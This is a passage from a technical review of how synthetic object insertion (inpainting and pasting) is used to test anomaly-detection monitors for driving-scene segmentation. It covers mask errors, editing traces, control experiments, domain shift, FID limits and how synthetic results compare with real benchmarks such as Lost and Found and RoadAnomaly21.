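Loiseau and colleagues also describe the refining pass inconsistently, applying it to the entire picture in the main text but only to the inpainted zone in the supplement. If it covers the whole picture, every pixel has passed through the generator, and comparing the monitor's scores before and after the edit no longer isolates the effect of the sofa. If it covers only the zone, the generator's traces are concentrated around the object. Subtracting the original Cityscapes photograph from an edited one would show which description is correct.

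### Errors in the automatic mask

In both pipelines, Grounded SAM produces the mask automatically. Suppose a sofa covers 5,000 pixels and the mask misses 500 of them. A perfect monitor would flag all 5,000, but the test would count those 500 as false alarms and report a precision of 90%.

In POC, the same mistake also changes the picture, because the mask controls the blending. If the mask omits the sofa's legs, the software replaces them with the original road. The mask then matches the picture fairly well, but the sofa appears to float. In the other pipeline, the legs stay visible but are labeled as street.

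The refining pass can also create a mismatch between the mask and the object. Loiseau and colleagues take the mask from the enlarged patch before refining it, so if refining moves a tail or a chair leg, the mask still shows the old position.

Shadows are a problem even when the object's outline is perfect. A large animal's shadow in low sun may cover as many pixels as the animal. The shadow is best left out of the score, as a hand-painted one would be, but Grounded SAM would have to outline it separately.

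### When the object fails to appear

A generator may also ignore the prompt, a failure called prompt neglect. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms. On an empty stretch of road, the model may draw more road instead of an object. If the tester asks it to replace a car with a penguin, it may draw another car.

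Checking that the region contains an object detects when the generator has produced empty road, but not when it has replaced a car with another car. Ilyas and colleagues therefore prompt Grounding DINO with the names of both the requested object and the original one, as in "penguin . car". If it detects a car, they restore the original pixels and label. If it detects nothing, they discard the box. In their main dataset, this check found 1,307 cars that the generator had replaced with other cars. In a monitor test, each of those would have been a known object marked as OOD, like the children in Lost and Found.

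The checker also makes mistakes, which Yang and colleagues measured by having people record whether the requested object was present in each of 1,000 inpainted images. The table shows how well four detectors matched those answers, with precision and recall calculated over images instead of pixels.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 38.7% |
| YOLOv11x | 94.8% | 50.9% |
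| YOLOv8x | 93.8% | 67.9% |
| MMDet | 86.9% | 58.5% |

Yang and colleagues chose YOLOv8x because Grounding DINO would have rejected about six in ten good images. Testers of unfamiliar objects often can't make the same choice, because the version of YOLOv8x used there was trained on the 80 COCO classes, which don't include crocodiles or wheelie bins. They need a detector that accepts any object name. POC may lose fewer good images than the table suggests, because its objects and settings differ.

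The rejected images are probably not a random sample, because a detector recognises a tiger most easily when it looks like the tigers in its training data, standing side-on in good light. Suppose the generator draws 70 ordinary tigers and 30 in odd poses, and the detector accepts 65 of the ordinary ones and 10 of the odd ones. The odd poses then fall from 30% of the images to 13%. The monitor might have failed on the rejected images, particularly if it uses features from a similar foundation model. Adding them all back would not help, because some are just badly drawn. The best remedy is for a person to look through a random sample of the rejects and restore the ones that show a recognisable tiger.

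### Generating the weather and the street as well

Liu and colleagues built ClimaOoD with ClimaDrive, a pipeline that generates a street and then adds an object to it. ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that makes it follow a given layout, generates the new street from a label map of a scene. The prompt combines a caption with the weather, type of scene and time of day. ClimaDrive then picks a box and inpaints an object there, using a prompt that also describes the scene, such as a tunnel on a rainy day. Grounded SAM supplies the mask.

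Generating the whole image can produce scenes such as a horse in a foggy tunnel, for which there may be no suitable photograph. However, none of the background then comes from a camera, which loses one of the main advantages of inpainting. Generated rain may also differ from real rain in ways that affect a monitor.

Liu and colleagues compared four monitors across six kinds of scene. Bad weather lowered AP by at most 2 percentage points for every monitor in every scene. The type of scene had a much larger effect. In clear weather, the RPL monitor scored 87.2% in car parks and 69.5% in tunnels. The small effect of weather could mean that the monitors work well in rain and fog, or that the generated weather is mild. The difference between scenes is also hard to interpret, because the objects and their sizes may vary too. Drawing the same map with the same object in each kind of weather would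 give a cleaner comparison.

### Agents that check and repeat the edit

*CAMEO* (2026) puts an image editor inside a loop of AI agents. One agent reads the instruction and decides what to check. Another can search the web for reference photographs, such as a pothole in the rain, or generate a reference image. A third writes a detailed prompt, and the editor produces an image. A critic then gives each inserted item four scores from 1 to 5, for how well it matches the request, how physically plausible it is, how well its edges blend in and how well it suits the scene. If any score is below 3, another editing model is told what to fix. In one case, the first edit left out a requested oil spill, and the loop added it.

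The test of *CAMEO* used 10,000 road photographs, 30 kinds of anomaly and 10 weather conditions. Four vision-language models compared its images with single edits by four image editors and preferred *CAMEO* in 56% to 68% of cases. People preferred it less often, in 34% to 56% of comparisons depending on the editor. They preferred the single edit in 22% to 29% and rated the rest as ties.

It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the checking. One judge gave the full system an average of 8.5 out of 10. The score fell to 8.0 with the critic but no corrections, and to 7.1 with neither. As described, both reduced versions keep the first edit, so they should produce equally good images, and the 0.9-point difference between them is unexplained.

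*CAMEO* was built to make convincing pictures, so a tester would have to adapt it. Its instructions alter the whole photograph, because they change the weather as well as the object. Several of its anomalies, such as cracks, puddles and paint spills, are more like parts of the road surface than objects, and a Cityscapes segmenter may be right to label them as road. None of the agents outlines the inserted item, so the tester would have to add a segmenter. The critic's last question might also lower the score of a dolphin on a motorway for being out of place, even though the tester would insert it for that reason.

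### Newer generators and strange objects

Yang and colleagues found that the stronger inpainting models, Flux and Qwen Image, favoured objects that suit the scene and gave less precise control over the inpainted region. They used Stable Diffusion for their dataset instead.

Liu and colleagues compared three versions of Stable Diffusion in ClimaDrive and found that newer versions generated images more like real ones. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower score means they are more alike. FID fell from 186.5 with version 1.5 to 175.2 with version 2 and 164.8 with SDXL, but they chose version 2 because SDXL needed about 70% more computation.

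These findings are compatible because FID measures how closely a set of images resembles real ones, not whether each image contains the requested object. A generator that draws a dog whenever the prompt asks for a crocodile could still get a good FID. Before choosing a generator, a tester can run the full object list through each candidate and have a person count how often each object appears. Editors have improved since these comparisons, so results for current ones may differ.

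### Several cameras and moving scenes

The pipelines described so far edit one image at a time, but a car usually has several cameras, and an inserted sofa may be visible in two of them. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edits real scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset with several synchronised cameras. A vision-language model chooses which views to edit and writes a separate instruction for each, then a reviewing model checks whether the results agree. The pipeline does not enforce consistent geometry, so the sofa could differ slightly in shape or position between views.

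Inserting objects into video is even harder. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a generative driving simulator that produces video from a first frame and a map of road users' positions. Simply editing an unfamiliar animal into the first frame often led to visual faults and inconsistent motion, because the map had no entry for the animal and so contradicted the frame. An adapted version carries such objects through the video more naturally.

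*ReactBench-AD* (2026) avoids both problems by rendering the object. It places 3D models into real driving scenes, across four time steps and up to four cameras, and changes only the pixels of the object and its shadow. A standard detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. But the 3D models are only of people and vehicles, which are known objects.

### Yields and costs

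Published yields range from 3% to over 90%, mainly because the projects counted different things.

| Project | Starting number | Kept | Who or what selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loiseau and colleagues | 23,040 generated images | 656 | People, who did not try to find every good image |
| Liu and colleagues | 10,230 generated images | 1,200 | People, who also balanced scenes and weather |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All inpainting attempts | 11% fewer objects than attempts | Grounding DINO |
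| Luo and colleagues | 3,446 suitable pairs of scene and hazard | 3,181 | A vision-language model, with manual checks |

Loiseau and colleagues write that the full set contains many more good images than the 656 selected, so the 3% selected is not a success rate. Their curators removed partial objects, such as animal heads, and objects whose colour saturation clashed with the street, a mismatch that the high guidance scale may have caused. The selection averages about 16 images for each of the 42 kinds of object.

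The 92% for Luo and colleagues looks better than it is, because a model had already rejected four fifths of the 17,850 possible combinations of scene and hazard before any editing. They inspected 168 of the approved images by hand and accepted 163. If the same rate holds for the rest, about 95 of the 3,181 images are faulty.

Liu and colleagues took their 1,200 test images from the 10,230 they offer for training. Anyone who trains a monitor on this set has to remove the test images first, or the monitor will be tested on images it was trained on.

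Checking the images can take longer than generating them. On an RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card from 2018, Loiseau and colleagues generated a complete 512-pixel street scene in about 4 seconds. At that speed, 23,040 images would take about 26 hours, though inpainting with a refining pass would take longer. A person who looked at each image for five seconds would need 32 hours, plus time to correct faulty masks by hand.

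## Finding out whether the monitor reacts to the object or to the editing

When a monitor flags an inserted sofa, it may have reacted to the sofa, to the way the tester inserted it, or to both. To find out, the tester has to change one thing at a time and compare the anomaly scores. Looking at the picture isn't enough, because people can't see every trace of editing, and some faults they notice at once may not change the score.

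### Sorting faults by the error they cause

When testing a monitor, it is more useful to know whether an editing fault misleadingly raises or lowers the monitor's score than how the fault looks. Lists of faults usually describe appearance. *A Survey on Industrial Anomaly Synthesis* (2025), for example, names blending artefacts, inconsistent boundaries and content that doesn't suit its surroundings.

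| Fault | Likely effect on the anomaly scores | How the monitor looks |
|---|---|---|
| Seam around the object | Raises the object's scores | Too good |
| Noise or sharpness that differs from the rest of the photograph | Raises the object's scores | Too good |
| Traces of the generator's decoder inside the object only | Raises the object's scores | Too good |
| Garbled signs or blurred road outside the object | Raises the street's scores | Too bad |
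| Weather, place or camera unlike the training images | Raises the street's scores | Too bad |
| Mask that misses part of the object or covers some road | Mixes the object's scores with the street's | Usually too bad |

A wrong mask also makes the other faults harder to measure. Suppose a monitor gives every sofa pixel a score of 0.9 and every road pixel 0.1. If a fifth of the mask lies on the road, the average score inside the mask is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The test also counts the sofa pixels outside the mask as normal street, and their scores of 0.9 raise the street's average. The monitor separates sofa from road perfectly, but the test reports a score that is too low for the sofa and too high for the street.

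Faults can also cancel out. For example, a seam may raise AP by about as much as a foggy background lowers it, so the measured AP is correct only by accident.

### How much direct evidence there is

Few experiments measure how strongly monitors react to editing. When Blum and colleagues improved their blending, the AP of two density monitors roughly halved. This is the clearest sign so far that monitors react to editing, but the objects changed at the same time, so the blending may not explain the whole drop.

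A comparison by Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, gives a similar hint. They trained two versions of Mask2Anomaly, a monitor built on a segmenter that classifies whole regions instead of single pixels. One version learned from unfamiliar objects taken from COCO and pasted into street photographs, and the other from unfamiliar objects that a diffusion model had generated together with the street. The version trained on pasted objects had the higher AP on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static (90.5% against 85.7%) but the lower AP on the real objects of Lost and Found (69.4% against 76.6%).

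One would expect that result if the monitor had partly learned to recognise pasting, or the unusual texture that Mu and colleagues worry about. But the public part of Fishyscapes Static, which Gao and colleagues used, has only 30 images, and their generated training images also included more varied weather. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues, another monitor, RPL, showed the opposite pattern. Its AP on the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static was 95.1% after training on inpainted objects and 89.6% after training on pasted ones. The size of the effect seems to depend on the monitor, so testers have to measure it for their own.

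### Inserting known objects by the same method

The most informative control is to insert known objects, such as cars and people, with the same software and range of sizes and positions. If the monitor flags inserted cars more often than comparable real ones, the editing is the likely cause.

Loiseau and colleagues ran this control by inpainting cars into Cityscapes scenes and comparing how segmenters responded to the inserted cars, real cars and inserted OOD objects. The responses to inserted cars were close to those for real cars and far from those for OOD objects. This is good evidence that their editing alone did not produce the high scores on the OOD objects.

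However, cars are an easy case, because they are common both in Cityscapes and in the images that generators learn from. Loiseau and colleagues derived their scores from the class outputs of ordinary segmenters, and a monitor trained on inserted objects may be more sensitive to editing. They also present the comparison as a plot instead of reporting false alarm rates, so a tester can't use it to correct a detection rate.

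de Jorge and colleagues added more kinds of known object to their test sets: cars, buses, bicycles, motorcycles, riders and other people. Their aim was to make sure that monitors were detecting anomalies and not just synthetic objects. A monitor that flags inserted cars does get a lower score on these sets, but perhaps not by much, because the cars are a small part of all the normal pixels. If inserted known objects made up 1% of the normal pixels, a monitor could flag two fifths of their area and still have a false positive rate of only 0.4%. de Jorge and colleagues don't report a separate score for these objects, which would have answered the question directly.

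Suppose a tester measures the rates separately and finds that the monitor flags 4% of real known objects, 30% of inserted known objects and 85% of inserted OOD objects. The editing may then account for 30 − 4 = 26 percentage points of the alarm rate on inserted known objects. This estimate comes only from known objects, so the monitor would not necessarily flag 85 − 26 = 59% of real OOD objects.

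The subtraction assumes that every alarm caused by editing falls on an object the monitor would otherwise have missed. But the monitor would have flagged many of the sofas with suspicious edges anyway, and an object flagged for two reasons counts only once. If the two causes act independently, the chances of no alarm multiply:

share not flagged = share not flagged without editing × share that editing leaves unflagged

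For known objects, this gives 0.70 = 0.96 × 0.73, so about 73% of the objects that would otherwise go unflagged stay unflagged after editing. For OOD objects, it gives 0.15 = 0.21 × 0.73, so without editing the monitor would miss about 21% and flag 79%. If the editing set off alarms only on sofas that the monitor would have flagged anyway, the monitor would flag 85% without editing. The same three measurements are therefore compatible with 59%, 79% or 85%, depending on how much the causes overlap.

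The true rate could even lie below 59%, because the editing may trigger more alarms on sofas than on cars. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5 and the editing adds 0.2 to every score. A car's score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and stays below the threshold, while a sofa's rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and sets off the alarm. Comparing the scores as well as the alarms would reveal the shift of 0.2 in the cars. A generator may also draw a crocodile less convincingly than a car, and the cars would then understate the effect of the editing.

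The inserted known objects also need to be comparable to real ones. Real cars stand in lanes and are often hidden behind each other, while an inserted car may stand alone in the middle of the road. Having the generator replace a real car with another car in the same place gives a close match. The 1,307 accidental replacements that Ilyas and colleagues found would have suited this purpose, although they were failures at the original task.

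### Re-editing an empty region

The tester can also run the whole procedure without adding an object. For inpainting, the tester prompts for bare asphalt and blends the result into the photograph through a sofa-shaped mask. For pasting, the tester cuts a sofa-shaped piece of road out of one photograph and pastes it into another. Any rise in the anomaly scores in that region comes from the editing.

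Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, show how strongly an almost invisible trace can affect detectors of AI-generated images, though they did not study safety monitors. In a generator such as Stable Diffusion, the decoder expands the compressed image, redrawing every pixel and smoothing away some of the camera's fine noise. To find out what the detectors were responding to, Nebioglu and colleagues switched the generated content, the redrawn background and the seam on and off separately. The table shows how often one detector flagged each version as AI-generated.

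| Version of the photograph | Generated content | Redrawn background | Seam | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | No | No | No | 1% |
| Compressed and expanded only | No | Yes | No | 91% |
| Inpainted, then real content put back in the edited region | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Inpainted | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Inpainted, then original background put back | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Inpainted by a model that works directly on pixels | Yes | No | No | 10% |

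The decoder's trace explains nearly all of the alarms, while the seam and the generated content hardly matter. Like the results for deepfake detectors, these percentages don't apply to safety monitors, though a monitor trained on generated objects might learn the same trace. A tester can use the same design to test any monitor. The version of the image that is only compressed and expanded is especially easy to make, since it needs no prompt, mask or object.

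Restoring the original background doesn't remove traces of editing from the edited region. When Nebioglu and colleagues gave the same detector only that region, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pipeline of de Jorge and colleagues restores the original pixels around the object, so any trace of the decoder lies almost exactly where the mask is. A pixel monitor that has learned to recognise that trace could therefore mark the right pixels without reacting to the object.

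Keeping the redrawn background spreads the editing trace over the street as well, so the trace no longer distinguishes the sofa from the road. But a monitor that gives one score per image could then tell edited images from untouched ones without detecting the sofa. A fairer test for such a monitor compares images with and without the sofa after the same generator has compressed and expanded both.

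If the scores on re-edited road stay low, the tester can mostly rule out the decoder and the blending as causes. This doesn't rule out faults that come with an object, such as a missing shadow or garish colours, because bare asphalt is easy to generate.

### Changing only the blending

To measure the effect of the edge, the tester keeps the same sofa in the same place and blends it in several ways, such as with a hard edge, a softened edge and Poisson blending. Developers already use this idea in training. *DeePaste* (2021) describes making several copies of a scene that differ only in the blending, so that a model learns to ignore the blending. It also warns that Poisson blending often hides large parts of an object. A lower score for that version may mean only that less of the sofa is visible.

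Averaging the scores separately for pixels near the outline and pixels well inside it helps distinguish a reaction to the editing from a reaction to the object. High scores only along the edge suggest that the monitor is reacting to the seam. If the scores in the middle of the sofa also drop when the edge is softened, the seam was affecting them too, because a segmenter uses the surrounding pixels to classify each one.

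The colours should stay the same during this comparison, since colour alone can change the result. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports tests of 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. In one test, a classifier was trained to classify reddish skin lesions, and a detection method based on its activations had a 31.5% higher AUROC for images with red ink marks than for those with black ones. To rule out other differences between the photographs, the researchers also recoloured objects while preserving their texture. Most methods did worse when the unfamiliar object's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relied on.

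Street monitors may not behave the same way, but the result is a reason to be cautious about blending steps that adjust colour. The tester can check for this effect by comparing the monitor's responses to white and grey versions of the same mattress with identical edges.

### Keeping a few real objects

These controls can't show how the monitor responds to a real sofa. Low scores on inserted cars and re-edited road suggest that the editing alone doesn't set off the alarm, but a generated sofa may still look more or less strange than a real one. The tester should keep a small set of photographs of real objects, ideally taken with the same camera in the same kind of street. Even a few dozen photographs of boxes and suitcases on a closed road could reveal a large difference between the monitor's scores for real and generated objects.

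### The same objects in three kinds of street

Domain shift can distort a test even when the editing is perfect. de Jorge and colleagues showed this by inserting the same 25 types of object into Cityscapes, the Indian Driving Dataset (IDD), and ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. All the monitors had learned from Cityscapes what a normal street looks like. The table shows the results for Mask2Anomaly before and after training on pasted COCO objects.

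| Street images | AP before | AP after | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 35.4% | 93.9% | 0.5% |
| IDD | 42.9% | 85.5% | 1.0% |
| ACDC | 10.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% |

After training, AP was lower for Indian traffic and bad weather, but the monitor doesn't seem to be worse at noticing unfamiliar objects there. It gave pixels of unfamiliar objects very high scores in every dataset, but it also gave normal pixels higher scores in the datasets that differ most from Cityscapes. For example, it gave high scores to the night sky in one ACDC image and to an unusual-looking car in one IDD image.

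de Jorge and colleagues attribute the drop to domain shift because the types of object were the same throughout. This is convincing for the trained monitor, especially since the false positive rate rose twelvefold between Cityscapes and ACDC. But the generator drew new objects for each photograph, so their size and quality may have differed as well. The shift also doesn't lower every result, since the untrained version had a higher AP on IDD than on Cityscapes.

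### Whether to include domain shift in the test

de Jorge and colleagues conclude that a test of unfamiliar objects should contain no domain shift, because vehicles will operate in areas that their training data represents well.

Gao and colleagues take the opposite view, because new objects and new conditions often occur together. They found that monitors trained on unfamiliar objects tend to become too uncertain about known objects that look different, such as a car in an unusual colour or a pedestrian in unusual clothes. They illustrate this with score maps but don't measure how often it happens. If it is common, it also complicates the control with known objects, because the monitor may flag an inserted purple car for its colour rather than the editing. Inserted cars should therefore have ordinary colours.

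Their remedy is to train on generated streets that vary in city, weather and time of day and also contain unfamiliar objects. During training, the monitor incurs a penalty unless an unfamiliar pixel scores higher than a known one by a set margin λ:

penalty = max(0, λ − (u_OOD − u_known))

Here u is the anomaly score. If the margin is 10, and a sofa pixel scores 12 and a road pixel scores 5, the scores differ by 7 and the penalty is 10 − 7 = 3. The known pixels come from both the original and the generated streets. Another penalty applies when known pixels score higher in a generated street than in the original photograph.

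Gao and colleagues tested their version of Mask2Anomaly on 200 ACDC images with objects inserted by the method of de Jorge and colleagues. Its average precision stayed between 88.7% and 91.3% in fog, rain, snow and darkness, while that of the standard Mask2Anomaly ranged from 71.0% in snow to 83.9% in fog. A test without domain shift could not have measured this improvement.

Liu and colleagues also want tests to cover bad weather and varied scenes, but their results support this less strongly. Their introduction gives an average FPR95 of 7.8% in clear weather and 11.0% in bad weather, but in their detailed results, bad weather raises FPR95 by only 0.4 to 2 percentage points for each monitor and type of scene.

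The two sides are partly answering different questions. Images without domain shift are better for testing whether a monitor can tell a sofa from a street, but images with domain shift are needed to test whether the monitor is usable at night, when a car trained mostly on daytime images may still have to drive. The argument of de Jorge and colleagues holds only if the vehicle stays within the conditions in its training data.

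A tester can use both daytime and night-time streets, each with and without the inserted sofa. If the sofa's score stays high at night while the scores on the empty street rise, the monitor still recognises the object but also reacts to darkness. A single average precision (AP) for all the images would hide this, so the tester should report the results for each condition separately.

### Why human ratings and FID are not enough

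Human ratings help find floating sofas and impossible shadows, but they don't show what a monitor reacts to. In a study by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 people judged whether images were real or edited. They recognised 64% of the inpainted images and mistook 28% of the real photographs for edited ones. The detector in the table above flagged 89% of inpainted images and only 1% of real ones. An edit that convinces most people can therefore contain a trace that software finds easily.

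People also judge whether a scene makes sense. They preferred objects that de Jorge and colleagues had placed on the road to objects placed at random, possibly because random placement could put a sofa on a wall. A monitor that ignores the layout of the street might give that sofa the same score as a sofa on the road.

FID has different limits. To calculate it, a neural network converts each image into a list of features. If μ is the average of the features in a set and Σ describes how they vary together, the distance between real images r and generated images g is:

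FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The formula includes neither the mask nor the monitor, and the sofa counts only as a small part of the whole picture. When Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original backgrounds in inpainted Cityscapes images, FID improved from 29.4 to 23.5, although the generated content was identical.

Loiseau and colleagues point out that FID also depends on the layout of the scenes. They compared several sets of images with real night photographs from ACDC. Unaltered daytime Cityscapes photographs had an FID of 236.5, better than the 254.2 for night images made by a GAN. But when they tested 40 segmenters, accuracy on the GAN images had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on real night photographs, while the correlation for the daytime photographs was below 0.43.

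That experiment concerned weather and darkness, but Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch with inserted objects. They compared two versions of their pipeline, with FIDs of 186.5 and 191.3. For the version with the worse FID, 191.3, measures of the segmenters' uncertainty on synthetic and real unfamiliar objects had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the other version. FID and correlation improved together when they changed only the version of Stable Diffusion, so FID can help to choose between generators. But the tester still has to run the monitor on the images to find out whether they test it fairly.

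## Checking synthetic results against real objects

Most researchers check results on inserted objects against a few sets of photographs of real objects. These sets differ from one another about as much as they differ from a set of images with inserted objects.

### The real reference sets

Fishyscapes Lost and Found is the closest real counterpart to a test on edited Cityscapes images. Its photographs come from Lost and Found, an older dataset whose makers left items on streets and car parks in Germany, as if they had fallen off a vehicle, and filmed them from an approaching car. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 112 stereo video sequences with 2,104 labelled frames for the original dataset and describes its design as similar to that of Cityscapes. According to *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), the Fishyscapes version has 100 validation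 and 275 test images, chosen to avoid objects Cityscapes already covers, such as people.

The similar streets and camera keep domain shift small, but the set has little variety. The validation images contain only seven kinds of object in about a dozen places, and Chan and colleagues found that the objects also vary little in size and position. Frames from one sequence show the same object from different distances, so 100 images provide far fewer than 100 independent tests.

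Chan and colleagues built the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark from two sets of photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 from the web that show animals, unusual vehicles and other strange objects anywhere in the picture. For RoadObstacle21, they took 222 photographs of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road, and added 105 from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the locations were in Germany and Switzerland and covered seven types of road, in daylight and clear weather. Road surrounds every obstacle, and the score excludes everything beyond the road.

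| Set | How the objects got there | OOD share of pixels | Main difference from Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | About 2.5% | The objects |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Placed on the street | 0.23% | The objects, most of them small |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Already in photographs from the web | 13.8% | Cameras, places and scenery |
| RoadObstacle21 | Placed on the road | 0.12% | Road surfaces |

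The figure for Static is the AP of random scores, which roughly equals the share of OOD pixels.

### Forty segmenters on inserted and real objects

Loiseau and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that results on inserted objects carry over to real ones. They ran 40 publicly available segmenters, from the small MobileNetV3 to the much stronger SegFormer-B5, on their inpainted images and on RoadAnomaly21, which they chose because its objects are about as large as their inserted ones. All 40 segmenters were trained only on Cityscapes.

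Ordinary segmenters don't output an anomaly score, so Loiseau and colleagues derived two from the class outputs. One is the largest raw class score at each pixel, where a low value suggests an unfamiliar object. The other is the entropy of the class probabilities:

H = −Σ p_c × log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is 0 when the segmenter puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly over all 19 classes.

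They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the 40 results on inserted objects and the 40 on real ones. This correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

| What they compared | 656 hand-picked images | All 23,040 images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on the objects' pixels | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Detection measures, such as AUROC and FPR95 | About 0.8 | Somewhat weaker |

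The detection measures, AUROC and FPR95, are the better guide for a tester because they compare the object with the street, as an alarm does. A segmenter that spreads its probabilities widely over the whole picture will have high entropy on inserted and real objects alike, even if it can't tell either from the street. AUROC and FPR95 may also agree less between inserted and real objects because the streets differ. Loiseau and colleagues note that the backgrounds in the web photographs already confuse weak models, which doesn't happen on Cityscapes streets.

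A larger set should reduce random error, so the weaker correlation on all 23,040 images probably comes from the faulty ones among them. Sorting the images is therefore worthwhile, although Loiseau and colleagues consider even the unsorted set acceptable for a rough estimate.

A correlation of 0.8 between synthetic and real scores still leaves a lot of error. If the AUROC on real objects has a standard deviation of 5 points across models, a linear prediction from the synthetic score has a typical error of 5 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 3 points. The synthetic test can therefore distinguish a poor model from a good one, but not two models that differ by a point.

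Scores on inserted and real objects can be highly correlated but still far apart. If three monitors catch 95%, 90% and 85% of inserted objects but 65%, 60% and 55% of real ones, the correlation is perfect, even though each monitor's detection rate is 30 percentage points lower on real objects. The study supports using results on inserted objects to rank models, but not to estimate detection rates on real roads.

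The wide range of quality among the 40 models also raises the correlation. In a simple model, a monitor's score on each set is its true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of q points, the correlation between the two sets is

r = q² / (q² + 5²)

With q = 10, this gives 100/125 = 0.8. For a shortlist of similar monitors with q = 3, it gives 9/34 = 0.26, even though the test images are no worse. A developer choosing between a few good candidates therefore can't count on a value near 0.8.

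None of the 40 was a dedicated monitor, so the study doesn't show whether the correlation holds for monitors trained on inserted objects.

Real sets don't agree perfectly with each other either. Chan and colleagues report AP for nine methods on both RoadAnomaly21 and the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and the two sets of figures correlate at only about 0.52. One method, which redraws the photograph from the segmenter's output and looks for differences, came third on RoadAnomaly21 and last on Lost and Found. Nine methods that work in different ways are harder to rank consistently than 40 segmenters scored the same way, so 0.52 and 0.8 aren't strictly comparable. Still, a synthetic test that disagrees with one real set may agree with another.

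### Current monitors on pasted and real objects

The table gives AP for four recent monitors, as reported by Mu and colleagues, who developed LARAD. UNO and Mask2Anomaly classify whole regions, while PixOOD works at the pixel level and has some of the newest published results.

| Monitor | Fishyscapes Static (pasted) | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
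| LARAD | 97.97% | 77.81% | 96.59% | 90.61% |
| UNO | 95.80% | 74.80% | 96.33% | 93.20% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 95.20% | 46.04% | 88.70% | 93.30% |
| PixOOD | Not reported | 93.55% | 68.88% | 88.90% |

Between Static and Lost and Found, AP falls by 20 to 49 percentage points. It is tempting to read that as the amount by which pasting flatters a monitor, but much of it is arithmetic. If s is the share of OOD pixels, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

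precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

Suppose a monitor performs identically on both sets, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. For every million pixels, it produces these results:

| | Static (2.5% OOD) | Lost and Found (0.23% OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| OOD pixels flagged | 22,500 of 25,000 | 2,070 of 2,300 |
| Normal pixels flagged | 4,875 of 975,000 | 4,989 of 997,700 |
| Precision | 82% | 29% |

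To reach a precision of 82% on Lost and Found, the monitor would have to cut its false positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.045%. (The real evaluation ignores about 19% of the pixels in Lost and Found, which would raise the 29% to 34%.)

The rarity of OOD pixels can't be the whole explanation, because FPR95 also gets worse, and it doesn't depend on how common those pixels are. FPR95 rises from 0.04% to 11.58% for LARAD, from 0.30% to 2.70% for UNO and from 0.82% to 4.36% for Mask2Anomaly.

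Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result to the very small, isolated obstacles in Lost and Found, which provide little information to a monitor that relies on the layout of the scene. Small objects also make it harder for any monitor to achieve a low FPR95. In a square object 200 pixels wide, only 4% of the pixels lie within two pixels of the edge, so a monitor can miss all of them and still detect 95% of the object. In a square object 20 pixels wide, the share is 36%, so the monitor has to detect most of those edge pixels as well.

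But RoadObstacle21 also has small obstacles, and LARAD's FPR95 there is only 0.07%. One difference is that false alarms count only on the road in RoadObstacle21, but across most of the picture in Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues show an example of LARAD wrongly flagging distant mountains, which would not count as a false alarm in RoadObstacle21.

Some of the gap may come from the pasting, but how much is unclear from these figures. A tester could paste objects into Cityscapes streets at the same sizes and positions as the Lost and Found obstacles, then score both sets over the same parts of the image. The remaining gap would be a better estimate of the effect of insertion, though the objects themselves would still differ.

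No simple account fits PixOOD's results. Its AP of 93.55% on Lost and Found shows that a monitor can score well even when OOD pixels are very rare. On RoadAnomaly21, where they are common, it has the lowest AP of the four monitors and an FPR95 of 54.33%. A developer with only one of these real sets could judge PixOOD strong or weak, depending on which set they had.

Scores labelled with the same dataset name may also come from different images. The table above gives Mask2Anomaly an AP of 46.04% on Lost and Found, but *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reports 69.41% on the 100 validation images. The lower figure probably comes from the hidden test images. Mu and colleagues seem to have mixed test and validation results, because their Lost and Found figures for another monitor, RbA, are identical to the validation figures. If the table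 used 69.41%, Mask2Anomaly's AP would drop by 26 points from Static to Lost and Found instead of 49.

### How training on pasted objects can flatter a monitor

For outlier exposure, developers usually paste COCO objects into Cityscapes street images. Blum and colleagues made the Fishyscapes Static test set in much the same way, using other objects. If a monitor learns during training what pasted patches look like, it will score better on the test without getting better at detecting real objects on the road.

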